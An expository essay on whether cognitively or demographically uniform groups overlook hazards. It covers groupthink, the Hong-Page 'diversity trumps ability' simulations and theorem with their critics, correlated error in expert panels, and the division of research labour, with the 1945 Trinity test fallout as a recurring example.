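# Cognitive diversity, standpoint epistemology and whether homogeneous groups overlook risks

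## What does it mean to say that a uniform group has blind spots?

Cognitive diversity is variety in how a group's members represent a problem and search for answers. Philosophers of science, psychologists and management researchers have studied whether this variety helps groups judge well, and whether people with similar backgrounds, training or outlooks tend to miss the same dangers. In this literature, a blind spot is a hazard or consideration that most members of a group fail to notice, or dismiss, for a reason they share. Any group overlooks things through bad luck or lack of time, but the claim about uniform groups is that their members' similarity causes some of these oversights, and that a group with different members would have caught them.

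Most of the evidence comes from business teams, laboratory groups and scientific collaborations, but the claim also comes up in debates about two younger fields. Existential-risk researchers study threats, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, that could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The AI risk communities are overlapping groups of researchers, company safety teams, policy institutes and funders who study how advanced AI systems might cause large-scale harm. People in both fields judge events with few or no precedents, and critics such as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a narrow membership has shaped what existential-risk researchers look for.

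### Unnoticed, dismissed or underweighted

In the weeks before the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945, scientists and physicians at Los Alamos, the secret wartime laboratory in New Mexico, had to consider what it might do to people living nearby. They worked inside one closed institution, and the families downwind had no part in the discussion. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, medical specialists alerted senior officials to the contaminated dust that the test would produce. J. O. Hirschfelder and John Magee warned in a memorandum of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation, but safety was not a top priority.

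A review like this can fail because nobody thinks of the hazard. Fallout from the test reached New Mexicans partly through rainwater cisterns and local milk and meat. A physicist who pictured dust settling on streets, and who had never drunk from a cistern, could miss these routes, while a ranching family would probably have mentioned them. (The memorandum does not settle whether anyone at Los Alamos did miss them.) A review can also fail when someone raises the hazard and the others dismiss it, perhaps because they think the speaker is alarmist. Or the group may accept that the hazard is real but give it too little weight against its other aims.

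The warning about dust fits underweighting best. Insiders saw the danger and put it in writing, so their similar backgrounds did not stop them from noticing it. The remaining question was how much the danger should count in wartime. Adding someone who knows about a hazard is the remedy when a group has not noticed it, but may change nothing when the group has already been warned and dismissed the warning. Underweighting often comes from deadlines, incentives or values, and a new member with no say over those will not correct it.

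### Kinds of diversity

Demographic diversity means differences in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality, class or disability. Cognitive diversity, as defined above, is what the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page call functional diversity. Viewpoint diversity means differences in values, politics or theoretical commitments. Authors draw the boundaries differently. *Hidden figures*, a paper in the philosophy of science, counts information and experience as cognitive differences if they are relevant to the task, and treats "liberal" as a demographic label when people use it to identify themselves.

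A group can vary in demographics, viewpoint or method without varying in the others. Six toxicologists from six countries who learned the same animal-testing protocol in the same doctoral programme are demographically mixed, but they will probably look for poison in the same places. Six men of the same age, class and nationality might include a nurse, an insurance actuary, a pipe-fitter and a historian of industrial accidents, who would look for risks in different ways. Two economists may disagree strongly about the welfare state and still run the same cost-benefit model on the same data, so including both gives a panel different viewpoints but very little variety of method.

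The kinds overlap in practice. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary of Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, being black or female does not in itself produce a different way of thinking. But people with different identities often have different social circles and experiences, which make different ways of thinking more likely. This link is statistical, and it would probably weaken in a profession that selects and trains its members for a single style of reasoning. Jeong (2024) argues in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* that an organisation can vary its members' disciplinary training without regard to who they are, but that some assumptions, such as those specific to one gender, are accessible only through demographic variety.

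Bunk's *How 'Diversity' Became the Master Concept of Our Age* traces talk of viewpoint diversity to a quarrel among American social psychologists in the 2010s, after Jonathan Haidt argued that a field made up mostly of liberals needed political opponents to check its prejudices. This is also an argument about blind spots, but its supporters often want to include different people than supporters of demographic diversity do.

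The word "diversity" covers all of this, so arguments often shift from one meaning to another. *Diversity is Diverse* (Jussim, 2022), a polemical article by a social psychologist, separates a broad sense, variety of any sort, from a narrow one, particular demographic categories that activists think deserve special attention. Whatever one makes of the polemic, the ambiguity is real and can mislead both advocates and sceptics. An advocate may cite evidence that varied methods solve problems better and conclude that a panel needs more women. A sceptic may cite evidence that gender mix made no difference in some firm and conclude that varied methods are worthless. Neither conclusion follows without evidence of how gender mix and variety of methods are connected in the group at hand.

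Even with the attribute fixed, people disagree about what would make a group diverse. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three concepts:

- On an *egalitarian* concept, a group is more diverse the more evenly its members spread over the categories.
- On a *representative* concept, a group is diverse when its proportions match those of some reference population.
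- On a *normic* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its members depart from a presumed norm, such as white men in engineering.

Their example is a Sikh festival in Vancouver. The crowd was nearly uniform in religion by the egalitarian standard but highly diverse by a normic standard that takes Christianity as the Canadian norm. It was also diverse by a representative standard that compares the mix of sects in the crowd with the mix in North American Sikhism.

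These differences can make an inference unreliable. Steel and colleagues discuss a literature review by Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh, who found that adding women to mostly male workplaces caused more discord than adding them to balanced ones. Joshi and Roh concluded that the bad effects of diversity weaken as a group becomes more balanced. If so, a few men joining a mostly female group should cause the same discord. The data could not establish that conclusion, because the mostly male groups were uniform and also dominated by a socially powerful majority, and either feature might have caused the discord.

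### The argument as a chain

With the terms fixed, the argument that a uniform panel should diversify in order to catch more hazards runs through five links:

1. People of different backgrounds have different information or methods.
2. Those differences bear on the hazard under review.
3. The members who have them voice them.
4. The rest of the group listens.
5. The group's decision improves.

The inference fails if any of its steps fails. Background may not produce a cognitive difference, as with the six toxicologists. A real difference may also be irrelevant to the task. Fluency in Portuguese, for example, doesn't help someone judge a weld. Page himself insists that cognitive diversity helps only when it is relevant to the task.

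Speaking up and listening receive less attention in popular versions of the argument. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2019) analyses them as information elaboration, the process by which a group draws out and examines the knowledge scattered among its members. Members share what they know, others combine it with their own knowledge, and the group repeats both steps with the new results. In the paper's example, a team wants to improve software for reading websites aloud, and a member with a visual impairment has run into a difficulty that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the technical expert can work out a redesign and the team can discuss it. But the team may still ship the fault despite its diversity, either because she keeps quiet to avoid offending the prominent colleague who designed the software, or because the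 others regard her as unreliable on the subject and don't follow up what she says.

Field research shows that these links do not always hold in practice. *The positive role of authentic leadership in organizations*, a study of Japanese workplaces, found that cognitive diversity was associated with less information elaboration at the individual level. The study suggests that norms of harmony may explain the result, but also that the tasks may have been of a kind that benefits less from discussion. *If it doesn't help, it doesn't hurt?* reports that information elaboration harmed the performance of gender-diverse teams when members misjudged one another's competence, so a team that exchanges information freely but trusts the wrong people may do worse than one that talks less.

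A group may hear a warning and believe it but still fail at the last link, as the planners of the 1945 test arguably did. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. These figures are invented, and real links are surely not independent, but even if each step is moderately plausible, the conclusion is much less so.

### Three mechanisms

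Researchers have proposed three mechanisms by which a varied membership could help, and they do not all need every link.

The most familiar argument is that outsiders bring missing knowledge. Jeong says they widen the group's resources, which include data, methods and the ability to recognize assumptions as assumptions. The philosopher Helen Longino argued that when all members of a scientific community share a background assumption, they don't notice it, and so don't criticize it, until someone who does not share it explains the same facts another way. Outsiders may also have local data that the group lacks. Jeong cites the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, whose interest in Argentine figures, and access to them, helped him identify phenomena that mainstream European and American economics had not explained. A related argument is that if nobody can shed their financial, political or personal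 biases, a group does better when its members' biases differ, because any consensus is then less likely to rest on a shared bias.

A mixed group may also make everyone check more carefully, including the members who were there before. Steel and colleagues, in their work on information elaboration, give two reasons. People who see visible differences in a group expect differences of opinion, so they prepare more thoroughly. People are also more inclined to agree with those they perceive as similar to themselves, and to want their agreement. Suppose one member makes a claim and a colleague has a document that contradicts it. In a uniform group, the colleague may assume that everyone knows roughly the same things, skim the document and miss the conflict. On this account, the benefit comes from a change in how the whole group behaves, so the first two links of the chain are unnecessary and the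 newcomer need not know anything special.

The last mechanism is that some social positions give better access to certain facts. This claim is associated with standpoint theory, the feminist tradition that connects what people can know with their place in relations of power. Jeong stresses how far it differs from the argument about missing knowledge, which involves no ranking of people. Under that argument, a mixed group does better than a uniform one because its members complement one another. If social position gives better access to facts, certain people are better placed to inquire into certain subjects, whoever else is in the group.

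The mechanisms therefore imply different results. If outsiders help by supplying knowledge, a newcomer who knows only what the others know should bring no gain. If they help by making the others more careful, the existing members' work should improve even if the newcomer says nothing. And if social position confers the advantage, a panel drawn wholly from the disadvantaged group could outperform a mixed one on the relevant topic, which the other two mechanisms give no reason to expect.

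### Groupthink

The best-known account of how a close group goes wrong is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis studied American policy failures, including the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs landing, and proposed that in a cohesive group under stress, the desire for agreement suppresses critical inquiry. Members explain away warnings, censor their own doubts and put pressure on dissenters. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, lists the conditions that Janis thought encouraged it, which include homogeneity of social background and ideology, insulation, a biased leader and a lack of methodical procedure. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that Janis added homogeneity only a decade after his first book on the subject, inferring it from the Watergate cover-up.

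Later tests have generally not supported the full model. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, none of which confirmed the whole sequence from conditions through symptoms to bad decisions. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in a role-playing experiment. According to Aldag, a critic of the theory since the 1990s, two held and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Esser is more sympathetic to the theory but also found little support for cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition. The evidence for leadership is stronger, as groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions in several experiments.

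The evidence on whether similarity among members contributes to groupthink is thin and mixed. None of the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed compared mixed groups with uniform ones. Clark McCauley reanalysed eight historical decisions and found that homogeneity was among the best predictors of groupthink, along with insulation and a leader who promotes a favoured option. But eight decisions is a small sample, and nearly all of them came from the set Janis had used to build the theory. In Esser's own study of the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, homogeneity was the only condition missing. McCauley also raised the possibility that members of less homogeneous groups go along in public without voicing their private doubts, even though the group looks diverse from outside.

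A uniform group can miss a hazard because none of its members has thought of it, even when there is no pressure to agree. Janis's work on groupthink was mainly concerned with warnings that a group suppresses or explains away. The claim that uniform groups have blind spots therefore should not rest on groupthink, and does not need to.

### Accuracy, fairness and legitimacy

Everything so far concerns accuracy, meaning whether a varied group sees more hazards or judges them better. People also want varied groups for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Excluding someone from a profession because of their background is unjust even if the profession's output would be identical without them, and Jussim, despite his criticism of diversity policies, names justice and science as two separate reasons to want researchers of varied backgrounds. Another reason is legitimacy. The families downwind of the 1945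 test had a claim to a say in a risk that others were imposing on them, whether or not they could have improved the forecast. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) examines whether diversity also has value for its own sake.

These aims can call for different panels. Steel and colleagues, in their paper on diversity concepts, note that democratic legitimacy is an obvious reason to want a body that mirrors the public. On climate change, a panel that mirrors the public's opinions will look very different from one that mirrors the opinions of climate scientists. Where evidence has driven the scientists' agreement, the second panel is the better guide to the facts. The aims may even conflict. Steel and colleagues suggest in their work on information elaboration that mixed groups may make people more careful partly because people stereotype outsiders or discount what they say.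 If so, some of the gain in accuracy depends on an injustice, and making a workplace fairer might remove that gain.

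## Has it been proved that diversity beats ability?

The claim that a varied group can outperform a more talented one has a mathematical version. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) reports a computer simulation in which a group of solvers picked at random did better than a group of the best individual solvers, and proves a theorem to explain why. Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". Political theorists such as Hélène Landemore used it to argue that democracies can decide better than experts, and lawyers cited it in a brief to the United States Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces. Page later wrote that the claim was true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true.

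Others have since reproduced the simulation, and the theorem holds once a missing condition is added. But both rest on assumptions that many real problems do not meet, and small changes to the model reverse the result. Landemore herself is now more cautious about the theorem. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, she and Sakai call it more controversial than the Condorcet Jury Theorem, an older result about majority voting.

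### The simulation

Each solver in Hong and Page's model has a perspective, which is a way of representing a problem, and a heuristic, which is a way of searching for better answers. In the simulation all solvers share one perspective and differ only in their heuristics. The possible answers are 2,000 points on a circle. The computer gives each point a random value between 0 and 100, so knowing one point's value doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours. Each solver tries to reach a point with a high value.

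A heuristic is a list of three different whole numbers from 1 to 12, each the length of a clockwise jump. For example, on a smaller circle of 200 points, a solver with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) that starts at point 194 first checks point 195. If the value there is no higher, the solver stays at 194 and checks point 198. If the value at 198 is higher, it moves there and checks the point 11 places further on, which is point 9 because the numbering starts again after 200. It keeps cycling through its three numbers until none of them leads to a higher value.

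Since the order of the numbers matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 different solvers. A solver's ability is the average value of the points where it stops, over all possible starting points. In a group, one solver goes as far as it can, the next starts from that point, and they keep taking turns until no member can go further. The group's score is again the average over all starting points.

Hong and Page compared the top-ranked solvers with solvers drawn at random and averaged the scores over 50 trials:

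| Group size and longest jump | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group's lead over the top solvers grew when jumps of up to 20 were allowed, which enlarged the population to 6,840 solvers. The lead shrank when the group size doubled from ten to twenty, because the top twenty solvers are more varied than the top ten.

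This happens because the best solvers resemble one another. A relay stops only where every member is stuck, and solvers with the same jumps get stuck at the same points. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the nine best solvers for each of several circles. On one circle, the nine together used only five of the twelve jump lengths, and all nine had both 4 and 12.

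The random solvers were only slightly worse individually, though. In a run that Hong and Page call representative, the best solver in the population scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. Choosing members at random lowered their average score from 87.1 to 85.6, but the random group scored 94.7 against the best solvers' 93.2. The simulation therefore compares varied, good solvers with similar, slightly better ones. It is no evidence that a varied group of poor solvers would beat a group of good ones.

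### The theorem

The theorem covers any finite set of possible answers with a single best one, and any population of solvers that meets four conditions:

1. A solver never ends at a worse answer than the one it started from.
2. No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
3. At every answer except the best, at least one solver in the population can find an improvement.
4. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

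Suppose someone draws solvers at random from this population and can draw the same solver repeatedly. By the theorem, with probability one, there is some group size at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of top scorers, provided the top scorers come from a large enough draw.

The proof has two steps. As a random group grows, it will sooner or later include someone who can make progress from each sticking point, so it always finds the best answer. Meanwhile, as the draw that supplies the top scorers grows, it fills up with copies of the single best solver, until the top scorers are all copies of it. They get stuck wherever one copy would, and by the second condition that happens somewhere short of the best answer. (Hong and Page say that the top scorers are exact copies only because they simplified the theorem to a finite set of answers. In their general version they are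 similar but need not be identical.)

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has four possible answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (1/4) | *b* | *a* | *b* |
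| *b* (1/2) | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* (3/4) | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* (1) | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

If all four starts are equally likely, solver 1 is the best. A second copy of solver 1 adds nothing, because both copies get stuck at *b* and the pair still scores 0.75. Solvers 1 and 2 together always succeed. From *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves from *b* to *c*, and solver 1 finishes at *d*, so the pair scores 1. But solvers 1 and 3 together score only 0.75. Solver 3 is as able as solver 2 and also differs from solver 1, but it too gets stuck at *b*. It differs from solver 1 at *c*, where it does worse. A different partner helps the best solver only if it can make progress from a point where the best solver is stuck.

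In this example, solvers 2 and 3 together get from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *c*, so they score 0.8125 on Hong and Page's measure, the average score, against solver 1's 0.75. Two weaker solvers with complementary skills can therefore beat a better one working alone. Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1 here, which is true if outperforming means reaching *d* from more starting points, but false if it means having a higher average score. Solvers 2 and 3 would still lose to solvers 1 and 2, and an employer would have to know where each solver gets stuck to choose between these pairs.

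### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She first showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. They had required only that some solver can move on from every answer except the best, and took this to mean that some solver can improve on it. But if two answers have the same value, one solver may move from the first to the second while another moves back, and the group gets stuck. The theorem needs the added condition that no two answers have equal value. Page replied in a letter in 2015. Grim and colleagues regard the objection as easy to work around, and point out that Page had already added a sufficient condition in his 2007 book.

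Thompson's more serious charge was that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrated this with a population of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers. The best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The theorem therefore compares the whole population with its best member, and its assumptions already guarantee that the population always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails.

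Hong and Page began by imagining an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the twenty top scorers and twenty applicants picked at random. The theorem does not cover that choice, because it compares a random group with copies of the single best solver rather than with twenty different people. It also assumes that extra copies add nothing, although two equally skilled people can divide the work. As Romaniega remarks, on these assumptions a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would solve no more than one would. Romaniega also shows why the theorem needs a single best solver. If two solvers tie for first place and each can make progress where the other is stuck, the top group can include both and solve everything, so no random group can do better. Exact ties are rare, but a real test has a margin of error, so several people may be indistinguishable at the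 top.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. This reply has some merit, because a simple theorem can still show which conditions produce a result, and the point about sticking points is useful. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, likewise argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. But the theorem's validity alone does not justify the uses people have made of it. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but call the result a relatively weak existence claim. It guarantees that suitable group sizes exist, but nobody can infer from it whether a particular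 panel of ten should give up some expertise for more variety.

The theorem does not explain the simulation either. No solver in the simulation can look more than 20 places ahead. Thompson points out that if the highest point on the circle is further than that from the second-highest, every solver that lands on the second-highest is stuck there, which breaks the theorem's third condition. Grim and colleagues agree that the simulation does not meet this condition, and they treat the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation. That seems right, so the case for "diversity trumps ability" rests on an experimental finding about a particular artificial problem.

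Thompson reproduced that finding but attributed it to randomness. Computer scientists have long known that randomised procedures often beat fixed ones. She argued that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn, who was otherwise very critical of her, thought her discussion of randomisation was valuable.

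Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, rejects Thompson's argument and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares heuristics position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same three jumps. Ten solvers can have the highest possible diversity on this measure while using only ten of the twenty available jump lengths, whereas ten random solvers would use about sixteen on average. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many jump lengths as possible, these groups significantly outperformed the random ones. So Thompson was right that Hong and Page's measure does not track what makes a group succeed, but wrong to conclude that randomness does. Groups do better when their members have a wider range of methods between them.

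### Luck and expertise

Grim and colleagues also ran the original comparison on a larger scale, with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes (a landscape is the circle and its values). The random group averaged 94.82 and the best solvers 92.53, and the random group scored higher in 97.6% of the runs. Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, repeated the work and found that the diverse groups usually do better.

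Grim and colleagues then asked whether the best solvers in this model should count as experts. An expert on the fuel efficiency of cars should do well on both this year's models and next year's. But on a random landscape, a solver that did well on one circle was lucky with that set of values, and is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The jumps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best heuristics on one circle, and in none of the best on the next two.

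To model problems where skill carries over, Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape. They assigned random values only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. With any smoothing, a solver's score on one landscape began to predict its score on others. A jump of 1 became very useful, because it lets a solver climb any slope step by step. With more smoothing, almost all the best solvers had a jump of 12, since a long jump offers the best chance of crossing a valley.

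Random groups did better than the best solvers up to a smoothing factor of about 4, and the best solvers did better beyond that. The best solvers' advantage was consistent but small. With a smoothing factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 and random groups averaged 0.756, on a scale up to 1. So random groups lost on roughly the problems where a high score was evidence of expertise.

This reversal depends on other settings too. On a landscape with a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers won when jumps were limited to 12, but random groups regained the lead when the limit was 24. Small groups did better with top solvers, and large groups with random ones. Grim and colleagues also replaced the relay with a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once and the group moves to the best point anyone finds. They found that the tournament strongly favoured random groups, whereas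 Hong and Page had reported that the choice between relay and tournament made little difference. In many respects, groups that mixed top and random solvers did better than groups of only one kind.

Reijula and Kuorikoski explain the original result more simply. With jumps of up to 12, ten random solvers have thirty numbers between them, and in nearly half of the trials those numbers included all twelve possible jumps. Such a group checks everything that any solver could check. It will beat a group with a few well-chosen methods, but only because the problem has so few methods that ten members can cover them all. A hazard panel of ten cannot have every relevant method, so this advantage would not carry over to it.

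They also tested a version with structure that able solvers can exploit, which they had introduced in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021). It adds a rising "stairway" of points to the random landscape, which only a solver or group with the right combination of jumps can climb. Able groups did clearly better when the group was small and the stairway needed few different jumps. Random groups did slightly better when the group was larger and the stairway needed more different jumps. Reijula's earlier *Value of cognitive diversity in science* modelled scientists with different ways of learning and similarly found that variety helped only on sufficiently difficult problems.

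Romaniega goes furthest and proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, "ability trumps diversity". In his version, members can disagree and undo each other's proposals, which can leave the group deadlocked. The able group's members never make an answer worse, and on some problems they all agree on the solution. The diverse group's members are very slightly less able, but in almost every situation one of them has a different idea. Romaniega shows that the able group does better at reaching the best answer. He argues that a modeller can get either conclusion by choosing suitable assumptions. This is fair, and it applies equally to his own theorem, which he does not present as a guide to building real teams.

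### Are unknown hazards scattered at random?

If these models are any guide, the right panel for finding hazards depends on whether experience with known dangers helps people find new ones. It often does. A toxicologist who has tested fifty solvents has learned something about the fifty-first, and an engineer who has investigated metal fatigue in bridges has a good idea where to look for it in a crane. These problems are like the smoothed landscapes, so six toxicologists with the same training may be an excellent panel for a new solvent.

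Dangers that surprise an entire field are more likely to be ones for which such experience is a poor guide. Skill at calculating the blast of the 1945 nuclear test would not have led a physicist to think of rainwater cisterns. When a hazard is unlike anything the specialists have studied, the panel gains more from covering many methods.

A purely random landscape is still too extreme, because nobody could become good at finding hazards scattered that way, and a panel would have no experts to give up. Most unknown hazards are probably only partly random, and a panel can't easily tell how much its experience will help, since it has not yet seen the hazards it is looking for. A sensible panel would therefore combine specialists with people who use methods the specialists lack. Those people should not be recruited at random, because groups that Grim and colleagues built for coverage did better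 than random ones.

The model also understates the value of coverage, because its groups look for a single best answer and discard everything else they find. A hazard panel usually wants a list, so a member who finds a danger that nobody else would have found contributes even if it is not the worst on the list.

### What the model takes for granted

The model represents each solver as a list of three numbers and includes nothing that corresponds to gender, ethnicity, class or nationality. Hong and Page say that their paper is only about differences in how people represent and try to solve problems, and they warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. The result therefore applies to demographic diversity only where background correlates with useful problem-solving methods.

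The model also leaves out the difficulties of communication. Each solver starts exactly where the last one stopped, and none withholds a finding or ignores another's. In terms of the five-link chain set out earlier, the model assumes that members speak up and that the others listen. It tests only whether different methods improve the outcome when everything else has gone well.

The model's most important assumption for hazard research is that all solvers agree on the value of every answer and see it without error. A newcomer who finds a better answer never has to persuade anyone, because the others recognise it at once. This is a fair description of some problems, such as finding a shorter route or a missing line of code, where the group can try a colleague's suggestion.

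A group studying dangers that have never occurred usually can't do this. Suppose a new member of a biosecurity panel describes a way a pandemic might start that nobody else had considered. The panel cannot observe how likely it is, and members may reasonably disagree about whether it belongs at the top of the list or not on it at all. The group may therefore dismiss a real danger that its most unusual member has found. Variety also has a drawback here that the model leaves out. More methods produce more candidate dangers, and when judgements contain errors, each extra candidate is another chance to mistake a minor danger for a major one.

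Shared standards may not be ideal. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, extends a model of scientific inquiry to scientists who judge solutions by different standards. Under certain conditions, they reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same standards. Hong and Page described a different benefit, since their solvers always agree about which answer is better.

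## Why can adding more experts of the same kind fail to catch a hazard?

A safety review adds experts in the hope that each will notice something the others missed. An extra expert helps less if they make the same mistakes as the others. Correlated error is the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases or in the same direction. Where it is strong, a large panel may be hardly better than a small one. In Hong and Page's model, for example, the best solvers all got stuck at the same points.

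### A detection example

Suppose five reviewers examine a plan and each misses 30% of its hazards. The panel misses a hazard only when all five reviewers do. If their misses are independent, meaning that knowing what one reviewer missed doesn't help predict what another will miss, the panel misses 0.3⁵ of the hazards, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose the five reviewers share the same training, and none of them will notice the 20% of hazards that lie outside it. Each reviewer also misses 12.5% of the remaining hazards, independently of the others. The individual miss rate is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the panel now misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ of the hazards, or about 20%.

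| Number of reviewers | Panel's miss rate, independent misses | Panel's miss rate, shared training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real training rarely has such a sharp cutoff. But they show why a second reviewer with the same training is useful while a tenth adds practically nothing.

Suppose the panel replaces one of the five with an outsider who misses half of all hazards, independently of the others. She misses more hazards than any of the specialists, but the panel's miss rate falls to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴), or about 10%. This assumes that the panel acts on all of her warnings. If it acts on only half of them, the rate is about 15%. The example also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

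An employer who tests reviewers one at a time can't detect the problem, because the individual miss rate is 30% with or without shared training. A test may even hide the problem if people in the specialists' own field write it, because it will probably contain only hazards already known in that field. Each specialist would then miss 12.5% of them, the five together would miss about 0.003%, and the outsider would still miss half. The panel would look almost perfect, and the outsider would look like a poor choice.

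### Averaging estimates

Panels also estimate quantities, such as how many people a chemical leak would injure, and often average their members' answers. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an exact rule for this, which he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. If the true value is 10 and three experts estimate 12, 14 and 16, their average of 14 has a squared error of 16. The individual squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, which average 18.67. The variance is 2.67, and 18.67 − 2.67 = 16.

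If the third expert says 4 instead of 16, that estimate is just as far from the true value of 10, so the average squared error of the individual estimates is still 18.67. But the variance is now also 18.67, and the error of the average is zero, because the third expert errs in the opposite direction from the others. Adding a hundred experts who repeat the original estimates of 12, 14 and 16 in equal numbers would instead leave the average at about 14.

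Page applied the rule to seven forecasts of the top dozen picks in the 2005 NFL draft. The forecasters' squared errors averaged 137.3 and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9, so the squared error of their combined forecast was 34.4. The best single forecaster's was 75. The combined forecast won't always beat every member, but its squared error can never exceed the members' average.

When experts make correlated errors, adding more of them can improve their average judgment only so far. Suppose each judge is right on average, with errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is then σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), which approaches ρσ² as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of judges does less well than four independent ones. In Page's example, a car company asks all its engineers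 which types of car will sell best over the next five years. Their predictions probably won't be good, since engineers tend to know little about consumer trends. They should do well at predicting which of two designs will last longer, because they understand different parts of the vehicle.

Page concludes from the theorem that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, but Romaniega warns that the theorem doesn't promise less error from more diversity. Average individual error and diversity are both calculated from the same estimates, so changing one will usually change the other. If the third expert above says 34 instead, the variance rises from 2.67 to 98.67, but the average individual squared error rises from 18.67 to 198.67, and the squared error of the average rises from 16 to 100. In one of Romaniega's examples, diversity more than triples and the squared error becomes over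 forty times larger.

Romaniega also points out that a group's error cannot exceed the average error of its members. Making members more accurate lowers that limit, whereas enough extra variance must eventually raise it. He criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small, but acknowledges that Page gets this right in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he says that choosing the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

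For a danger with no track record, a panel can't easily use the theorem to choose its members. A different estimate helps when it offsets the others' errors, but nobody knows whether their estimates are too high or too low. Averaging can also hide a hazard that only one person has noticed. If four reviewers score a hazard 0 out of 10 because they have never heard of it and an outsider scores it 10, the average is 2, and the hazard may drop off the list. A panel looking for hazards should investigate the outlying score before averaging the scores.

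### Spreading out over different problems

A panel reviews a plan it is given, but a research community also has to do hazard selection, which means deciding which dangers to study and fund. A community can overlook a danger simply because everyone is working on another one. In the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher studied the similar problem of how scientists come to divide themselves among competing lines of research.

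Suppose ten researchers are looking for the cause of an industrial illness and can use either of two methods. With unlimited staff, one method would have an 80% chance of success and the other 40%. One researcher gives a method half its maximum chance, and each additional researcher closes half the remaining gap to that maximum. If each considers only which method is better, all ten choose the same one and have just under an 80% chance of finding the cause. If seven use the better method and three use the weaker one, the chance that at least one method succeeds is about 87%, provided the methods succeed or fail independently.

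Self-interest may lead researchers to divide themselves in this way. If each successful method earns a fixed amount of credit, which its users share equally, the better method becomes less attractive as more researchers use it. With these invented numbers, nobody gains by switching once seven researchers use one method and three use the other, and this split is almost as good as the best possible one, six and four. Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, used models of this general kind to show that self-interested scientists can reach an optimal division of labour under certain assumptions.

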